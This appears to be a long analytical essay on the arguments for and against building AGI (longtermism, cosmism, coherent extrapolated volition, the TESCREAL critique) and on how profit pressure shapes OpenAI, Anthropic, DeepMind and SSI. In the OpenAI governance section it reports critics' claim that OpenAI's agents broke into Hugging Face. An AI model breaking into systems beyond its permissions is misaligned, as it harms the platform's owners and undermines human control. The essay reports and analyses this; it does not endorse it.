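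OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all rely on some version of a simple argument. Disease, poverty and drudgery spoil many lives. People could relieve much of this with more intelligence, which AGI would supply cheaply. Anyone who can prevent great harm without sacrificing too much should do so. Someone should therefore build AGI and make it available to everyone.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal (2025) doubts that hunger, war and climate change persist because of a lack of intelligence. In her view, ending them takes cooperation and political change on a scale nobody has managed. A defender of AGI can answer that this is truer of some problems than others. For example, cooperation between governments is not enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, because nobody knows how to cure it. This answer supports the case for AGI in medicine much better than it supports the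 promise to end poverty.

"Benefiting everyone" also leaves open how to share the benefits. Suppose AGI doubled every income in the world. A person living on $1,000 a year would have $2,000, a person on $100,000 would have $200,000, and the gap between them would grow from $99,000 to $198,000. Although both would gain, a utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, would still move money to the poorer person because an extra dollar does more good there, while an egalitarian would object to the gap itself.

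Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. This would share the gains widely among Americans, but a Kenyan who lost her job to AGI would get nothing, which fits poorly with a mission to benefit all of humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. This scheme could cross borders, but it would bind only the companies that chose to sign.

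### The size of the future

Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks today. They reason that future people matter as much as people alive now and could vastly outnumber them. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so if people today can make it less likely, longtermists think doing so should come before almost everything else, including getting AGI's benefits sooner. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" and feared spoiling a future of that size.

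In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what this means for how fast technology should develop. If civilisation could last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains the same amount. Bostrom's own figure for the delay is roughly the same.

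Someone who counts only people now alive will be far less willing to delay AGI than a longtermist. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AGI could save all of them, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AGI killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. By the longtermist calculation, a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AGI is and still disagree about whether to delay it.

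Longtermism can support building AGI, because a safe AGI might protect people from engineered diseases and other threats, and because humanity would probably need very advanced technology to have a very large future. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But longtermism can also support delaying AGI for decades or centuries, since waiting would sacrifice so little. Longtermists on both sides share an ethical theory but disagree about facts, such as how much safer a delay would make AGI.

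Critics object that these sums allow a guess about the distant future to outweigh any present need. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives counts for more than saving everyone who would otherwise die this year, and nobody can check the guess. Toby Ord replied in *The Precipice* (2020) that the risk is far larger, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. This is a good reply, but it also makes longtermism less necessary, because at those odds the eight billion people alive today already have enough reason to be careful.

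### Knowledge for its own sake

The case for building AGI out of curiosity rests on the view that understanding is good in itself, even if it has no practical use. Intelligence is a major unsolved puzzle, and building a mind may be the best way to understand one. Many of the university projects in 2020 were motivated by curiosity, and DeepSeek and xAI now cite it as a motive.

In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he expected governments to misuse AI. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

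Hinton's answer explains why a scientist would want to do the research, but not why other people should accept the risk. The philosopher William Frankena included knowledge in a long list of things worth having for their own sake, along with life and health. Medical researchers need their subjects' consent even when the knowledge would be valuable. A researcher could reply that a small model of human memory endangers nobody, and this was probably true of most academic projects in 2020, though Fitzgerald and colleagues still saw a role for review boards that evaluate risky research. A company that trains frontier models would have a much weaker case for calling its work harmless.

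It is also unclear whose knowledge an AGI's discoveries would be. If an AGI produced a theory that no human could follow, people would have the answer but not the understanding that was their reason for seeking it.

### Better minds than ours

Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan gives examples such as indefinitely long lives, new senses like echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. Cosmists go further and value the growth of intelligence through the universe for its own sake, whether or not humans are the ones who carry it on.

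The AI researcher Hugo de Garis set out the starkest form of cosmism in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect of godlike ability. He reasoned that if greater minds are worth more, and artilects would be unimaginably greater than people, then creating them is worth the risk that they will replace us. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), took a milder view in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, arguing that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

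In de Garis's argument, greater intelligence means greater worth. In the standard counterexample, which appears in Yudkowsky's essay, a machine trained to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The machine would be very good at reaching its goal, but the universe would be worthless. A cosmist can answer that humanity's successors must also be conscious and have values worth passing on. But then someone has to specify those values and build them in, and a project that can do this reliably could presumably build an AI that leaves people alive.

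Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, calls himself a cosmist but makes choice central. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) he names joy, growth and choice as basic values, and he would let people remain ordinary humans if they preferred. Those people would, however, live at the mercy of far more powerful neighbours. Goertzel has suggested a partial remedy, an "AI Nanny" only somewhat smarter than humans, which would keep order and hold back further leaps until people understood them better, though everyone's freedom to choose would then depend on it.

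Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejects the idea of building a successor to humanity. His 2013 paper argues that machines should be inferior to people by design and have no rights, so that people can use them as tools and discard them. This arrangement would protect people from being outvoted or outgrown, but it would be deeply wrong if the machines could suffer. Yampolskiy could reply that engineers should avoid building machines that suffer, but engineers would need a reliable test for suffering to know that they had succeeded.

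### AGI for democracies, or for one's own nation

In arguing for a coalition of democracies, Amodei assumes that whoever leads in powerful AI could dominate everyone else for a long time. He also assumes that elected governments, because they answer to their citizens, would use that position better than authoritarian ones. If both assumptions are true, even people in authoritarian countries are better off when democracies lead.

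Elected governments answer to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government with AGI would need them much less, so the technology could weaken the accountability that makes democracies more trustworthy than autocracies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. That rule is sensible, but it would have to restrain the same government that controls the AI.

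The argument that one's own nation should have AGI relies on loyalty. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their success to the United States and have a duty to help defend it. Most people accept such duties, but citizens of every other country have them too, so loyalty gives an outsider no reason to think that one particular nation should have AGI. Special duties also don't usually permit people to endanger strangers. A parent may favour her own child, for example, but may not put other children at risk by driving recklessly past their school.

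### Who decides what AGI should value?

These views all concern what AGI is for, but an AGI able to act independently would also need values of its own, and somebody has to choose them. At present, its developers do. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company's models should behave. Developers know the technology and can correct mistakes quickly, but they are a small, unelected group.

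Public participation is the obvious alternative. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The exercise showed that a company can use public opinion to train a model, but Anthropic remained free to ignore that opinion, and only Americans were consulted.

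*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that participation should begin much earlier, when deciding what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building at all. It suggests using elected representatives and citizens' assemblies to combine expert knowledge with public judgement, rather than holding a referendum on every issue. It also warns that openness is not enough, since people without specialist training can do little with a published method. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, publishes its methods, but 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers come from developed nations.

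Yudkowsky objects to any plan that fixes today's opinions in place, whether a company's or the whole public's. People in 1800 would have found much of modern America horrifying, including interracial marriage, and people today may be just as wrong about something. He wanted an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and were wiser.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky calls this proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He introduces it with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

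The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone alive, estimating what they would want if they knew more, had thought faster and for longer, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who does not hate, the AI should give weight to what Fred would want without the hatred.

Three measures tell the AI how far to trust an extrapolation:

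- Spread is how unpredictable the answer is.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would be annoyed both to get a banana and not to get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would weigh how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Stopping something should require much less agreement than starting it. For example, if wiser versions of ourselves attached a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might reasonably stop people from destroying any. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

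Even these rules were provisional, because CEV was meant as a starting point. The AI would work out what arrangement people wanted next, which might not include such an AI at all. This is also why Yudkowsky refused to start by giving each person a separate wish. That would leave no shared process to undo a mistake, whereas a collective process could still decide to hand control to individuals later.

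Part of the purpose was to give people no reason to fight over the AI's starting values. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled, cautious and afraid of their own errors, and he tries to follow the advice he would want them to follow. He would not want them to program their present beliefs into the AI, so he should not program in his own. The hope is that rivals who disagree about what is right can still agree on a method for finding out.

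Bostrom discusses CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one form of indirect normativity. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom's reason for this approach is that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to have true beliefs, including about ethics. He also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. That could go badly for humans if, for example, the right act were to replace us with happier beings, so he suggests as a compromise that the AI do what humanity's CEV prefers among morally permissible acts.

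Yudkowsky answers some of the several serious objections to CEV in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He now says that nobody should attempt CEV with a first AGI because it is far too complicated. He thinks the first system should do a limited task, and the people involved could agree on CEV for the second.

One worry is that most people might be selfish even on reflection, and would approve of owning artificial people as slaves. Yudkowsky's answer is to check the result for all humanity against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If they would reject it, the AI would run the process again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If they would reject the second result too, the AI would shut down. This would stop the worst outcomes, but it gives the makers a veto,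 even though Yudkowsky had insisted in the 2004 essay that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

Bargaining raises another problem. Yudkowsky wanted minorities with strong convictions, such as vegans, to protect what they cared about most, so he borrowed a model from Bostrom in which representatives of different views negotiate. In one version, a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and everyone else would gain by agreeing. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and in 2023 Yudkowsky accepted that it rules out using a random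 dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliable enough to implement CEV.

In perhaps the most practical objection, a commenter on Arbital asks why everyone's wishes should have equal weight if the aim is to prevent conflict. Equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to resist. Yudkowsky replies that "everyone now alive" is a simple choice that people can agree on without further argument. It is simple, but the commenter lists alternatives, including all humans who have ever lived and all creatures whose wishes an AI could extrapolate.

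CEV and public participation differ most over what makes a decision legitimate. Yudkowsky holds that a good enough prediction of what people would conclude can substitute for their actually reaching that conclusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, argue that people have to bring their conflicts into the open and debate them, and that a solution experts design from above does not count as theirs. Under CEV, someone who disliked the AI's verdict could not show that it had mispredicted what a wiser version of her would conclude, since only the AI would have modeled that version.

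### Two criticisms from outside

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the family of ideas that many of these arguments belong to. In a 2024 paper they group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Extropians hope for unlimited human improvement, singularitarians expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

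Jaiswal summarises how Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres trace the other six ideologies back to it. They also find the same discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with IQ in today's communities, and point to billionaires who have given these causes tens of billions of dollars. In their view, talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while avoiding responsibility for harm to workers, users and the environment.

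Brennan asks whether the TESCREAL label is informative. In a left-wing reply, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), liken the label to a conspiracy theory because it turns a loose collection of views into a single movement. The grouping blurs a distinction that matters for policy, because it puts people who want to speed AGI up together with people who think it will kill everyone. Torres has replied that the two sides picture more or less the same future, which may be true, but they want governments to do opposite things now.

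The history is a reason to examine closely which traits supporters of longtermism and transhumanism call improvements, but it does not refute either view, since a sound argument can have disreputable origins. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Developers can answer that they test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. Such tests can reveal dangers that someone has thought of, but they cannot cover every use of a general-purpose system.

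Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements in the definition of AGI itself. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Defining AGI therefore partly means deciding which abilities matter. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do for each other. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Other definitions ignore physical skill, whereas a test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

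Another common choice is to treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. An AI that is intelligent in this sense can serve its designers perfectly without being able to ask whether their goals are worthwhile. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that people might prefer machines that can disagree about goals, though Yampolskiy presumably would not.

How developers define AGI affects which systems they build, even if people will judge those systems by what they do. Definitions guide funding and measurement, and once an industry has organised itself around a measure, the measure is hard to change, as universities have found with rankings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a neutral definition is impossible, so they ask people to state their values openly and let others dispute them.

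### The case for not building AGI

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined systems for specific purposes and stop trying to build one that does everything. Yudkowsky has reached a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises. In 2004 he hoped to build a superintelligence himself, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international ban on building one.

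The argument against building AGI does not depend on longtermism or on any view about Silicon Valley. AGI would expose everyone to a serious risk of dying or losing control over their lives. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people without their consent, unless doing so is the only way to avoid something worse. Most people have not consented, and specialised AI could provide many of the benefits of AGI. Therefore, nobody should build AGI, at least until it is much safer and the public accepts it.

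Those who expect great benefits reply that refusing to build AGI also harms people without their consent, since some will die of diseases that AGI might have cured. The reply is strong if specialised systems would miss those cures, as Amodei believes, and if the risk of catastrophe is small. It weakens as that risk rises, because a catastrophe would kill the sick along with everyone else.

The most common reply to the case against building AGI is that it is coming anyway. Yudkowsky once thought something close to this. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. Even if that is true, it does not make building AGI right, just as a thief is not excused because someone else would have taken the money. A developer also has to believe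 that its own AGI would be better than the one that would otherwise arrive, which is the "better us than them" argument.

Whether AGI is inevitable depends largely on what it costs to build. In 2004 Yudkowsky feared that cheaper computing would let less and less skilled "dabblers" build AGI, and that no government could find them. Today's most capable models need huge data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make, and governments can find and regulate both. If better methods let people build AGI on ordinary computers, his doubt about laws will be much harder to answer.

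## How far does the need for profit shape projects that say they serve humanity?

Frontier projects need data centres and chips that cost more than a university or an ordinary charity can pay, so almost all of them have had to find investors or a rich parent company. Only three of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey stated a profit goal, but a company can need profit without having it as a goal, and the need may affect its conduct just as much as a goal would.

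### From training costs to early releases

A developer has to pay for computing power, often under contracts it signs years before it knows what the resulting models will earn. Few developers have that much money, so they sell shares or borrow. Investors expect the company to become more valuable, so it has to sell something, and its models sell best while they are better than the competition. If it holds a model back for six more months of testing, rivals may catch up while it continues to pay for the computers. This creates pressure to release models early, even if nobody involved is greedy.

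Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which would not quite cover those payments, let alone salaries. The company therefore has to keep growing or keep raising money, and so far it has done both. Its quarterly revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, and the share sale raised $119.5 billion, of which $26 billion came from seven technology companies that bought privately, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

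Falling behind rivals quickly hurts an AI company's sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He links the slowdown to a period when its models were less useful in practice than its rivals'.

In his 2017 survey, Baum used the term "profit-R&D synergy" for long-term AGI research that earns money in the short term. If there is little synergy, a company has to choose between AGI research and products, and its investors will usually prefer products. Universities, governments and patient billionaires would then do most of the AGI research. If there is a lot of synergy, commercial pressure speeds up AGI research. It was reasonable to be unsure how much there was in 2017, when DeepMind was losing money every year. Today a developer's latest step towards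 AGI is also the product it sells. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion, about 13 times the figure for the same months of 2025.

Xinhua also reports a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but most of it is probably an accounting effect, so it may not contradict the idea that the research pays. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and the debt it had to record grew as the estimated value of the shares rose. Mowshowitz attributes the first half's loss of about $80 billion to this, and calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over those six months. Sales now roughly cover the company's running costs, but not the much larger bills to come.

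OpenAI has made a similar bet. In November 2025, Altman said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue.

The commercial incentive now extends to the research that worries safety experts most. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. When self-improving AI was only a theoretical scenario, a company could decide against it without giving anything up, but a company that depends on it would now have to abandon its business plan.

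### OpenAI's three legal forms

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. A US non-profit has no owners and cannot distribute profits, so OpenAI could not make up the difference by selling shares.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, and it was designed for that case. If AGI produced most of the world's wealth, nearly all of OpenAI's share would belong to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

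On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The investors had no vote. But almost all of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, so the board risked controlling a company with almost no staff. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

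There is little evidence that this crisis was a victory of profit over safety. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The staff had a financial interest, since many were about to sell shares at a high price, but they were also loyal to Altman and angry about a decision that the board had barely explained. The crisis is better evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power when employees and a major investor can take the company's work elsewhere.

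A year later, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control and leave it as a wealthy shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the plan because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. On 28 October 2025, the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

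Pritchard (2026) explains in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that the foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but only the foundation appoints the company's board. It can also remove directors. Under the terms agreed with the two states, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release.

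In exchange, investors got ordinary shares, so their returns are no longer capped. The foundation has its 26% and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This deal is worse for the public if AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which is the scenario the founders designed the cap for. It may be better if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, because the foundation now owns a large stake outright.

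### What the foundation has done with its position

The stake has made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on a new tax filing, the stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation had begun the year with $14 million on hand.

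The foundation's stake in OpenAI is probably worth more now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest target valuation as $1.25 trillion, at which a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. The true figure is likely to be lower, because any new shares OpenAI has sold to others since the restructuring will have reduced the foundation's percentage.

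The OpenAI Foundation has started spending slowly. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it has approved another $1 billion over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million of that. The law requires most American private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it has a different legal status, but 5% of its assets would be over $8 billion. However, it has held its stake in OpenAI for only a year, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into grants.

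Holding its wealth in OpenAI shares gives the foundation a conflict of interest. If it stopped a release and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $17 billion at the 2025 valuation, many times what it has ever given away. A charity with its money spread across the stock market could restrain OpenAI and still have almost all of its money for its other work.

The overlap between the boards adds to the problem. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. The agreement required OpenAI to have a second independent director within a year, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline.

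The *OpenAI Report Card*, which a group of critics published a year after the agreement, says that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but ignored their intent. The critics suspect that Christiano's appointment was public relations, because it followed news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also list deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal stake. For example, about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares. Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

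Those stakes make it harder to trust the same people to put a charity's mission first, though they do not prove that the contracts were bad for OpenAI, which may have needed the chips. The critics make a less careful case on safety. They write that OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since the restructuring, naming four, but two of these (Superalignment and AGI Readiness) closed in 2024, at least a year before it.

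OpenAI's leaders promised to create one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world, and the OpenAI Foundation is one when measured by assets. The Foundation presents its grants, for projects such as AI forecasting for small farmers, as a way of advancing the mission. Such forecasts are useful, but they do not answer critics' complaint about who decides what the company does with AGI. The best point in OpenAI's favour on that issue is that it kept nonprofit control, which many investors would have preferred it to drop, although it did so only after two attorneys general had become involved.

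Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its non-profit origins, but a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk was poorly placed to defend OpenAI's mission, because his own company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. The verdict left the attorneys general free to enforce their agreement with OpenAI, and outsiders who think the company is breaking that agreement now depend mostly on them.

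### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the beginning, so it never had to convert a charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit. Delaware law gives directors a great deal of discretion over how to strike that balance, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, which leaves out the people who are supposed to benefit.

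For this reason Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a purpose rather than to enrich a beneficiary. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, and it was to choose more as time passed and the company raised money. It can now choose four of seven.

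The trust shares power with several other groups through five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
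| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public shareholders have very little power under this arrangement. The founders can use their single Class F share to outvote them on general matters, including the choice of the other three directors. A hostile investor could buy every Class A share that the founders do not own and still be unable to replace the board, which should reassure anyone who fears that the stock market will force Anthropic to cut corners.

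However, the trust may be weaker than its four seats suggest. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if the employees agree. He also doubts that it is really a safety body. None of its trustees made a career in AI safety. Neil Buddy Shah runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to head the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist.

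Vacancies can also affect the balance of power on a board. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. This left three directors in the trust's seats and three in the others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how its powers might end.

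In practice, much depends on Anthropic's founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, so keeping the pledge would leave a founder with about $4 billion. The pledge greatly weakens the personal motive to put profit first, though founders with causes to fund may still want the shares to rise. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days.

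Suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the sale and also competes with it through DeepMind. Neither company can vote its Anthropic shares, but Zinner explains that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay. He adds that the existence of these rights is not evidence that suppliers have used them. The rights would matter most if Anthropic wanted to slow down for safety reasons, because its income would fall while its payments stayed the same.

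### A parent company, or nothing to sell

DeepMind has little need to court investors because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Alphabet's profits paid for years of research with no obvious product, including the work on games and proteins that made DeepMind famous. But Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and DeepMind's mission has no legal force within it. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, including a possible non-profit structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

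DeepMind has become more commercial since ChatGPT. Google merged it with Google Brain in 2023, and the combined group now builds the Gemini models that run in Google's products. In 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a new version of its protein tool, without the code, and barred commercial use of the free online version. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to develop drugs. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November for academic use. Academic researchers got most of what DeepMind's mission promised them, about six months late, and Isomorphic kept its commercial advantage.

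Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressures by planning to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) notes that investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, when it had neither revenue nor a product. This suggests that a developer does not have to sell something early, but its investors still expect a return and can wait only as long as they believe one is coming.

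By November 2025 Sutskever had begun to reconsider, telling Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something sooner, both because superintelligence could take a long time and because people may need to see powerful AI to understand it. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake that would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion that August, when investors were expecting a first model. Releasing a model for people to study would fit Sutskever's second reason, but selling subscriptions to it would be much harder to reconcile with the original plan.

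### Does the money serve the mission?

Defenders of the commercial route argue that a developer with no revenue would have no influence over how AGI turns out. OpenAI as it was in 2015, with $130 million in donations, could not train a competitive model today. A company at the frontier can study the most capable systems directly, hire the researchers who understand them, and speak to governments with authority. If it withdrew, its customers would go to a rival that might care less about safety. Anthropic's founders reasoned this way when they left OpenAI, and the argument has some force. Safe Superintelligence avoided the market for two years and published no research in that time, so no one else could use whatever it learned about safety.

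The opposing argument is that a company can use this reasoning to excuse almost anything. If staying at the frontier is necessary for the mission, then so is every product launch and funding round that keeps the company there. No single compromise looks like a betrayal, because each makes sense given the one before. OpenAI, for example, accepted investors to fund its research, then removed the cap on their returns to attract more. By the end, a 26% stake had replaced the founders' promise to give the public most of the wealth from AGI.

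A company would likely seek revenue, release products quickly and publish a sincere-sounding mission statement whether profit or the mission came first. Telling which comes first requires looking at decisions where the two conflicted. Anthropic has made some of these in 2026. It lost revenue in a dispute with the Pentagon, and it delayed training its next model within two weeks of its shares starting to trade. These decisions are some evidence that the mission matters, although they can also win customers who want a careful supplier. They would be stronger evidence if the company kept to them after a rival had taken the business.

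Promises of resources are easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. It closed the team within a year, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received that much. If a developer published each year the share of its computing power that went to safety research, outsiders could see whether growing revenue was paying for more safety research or only for larger models.

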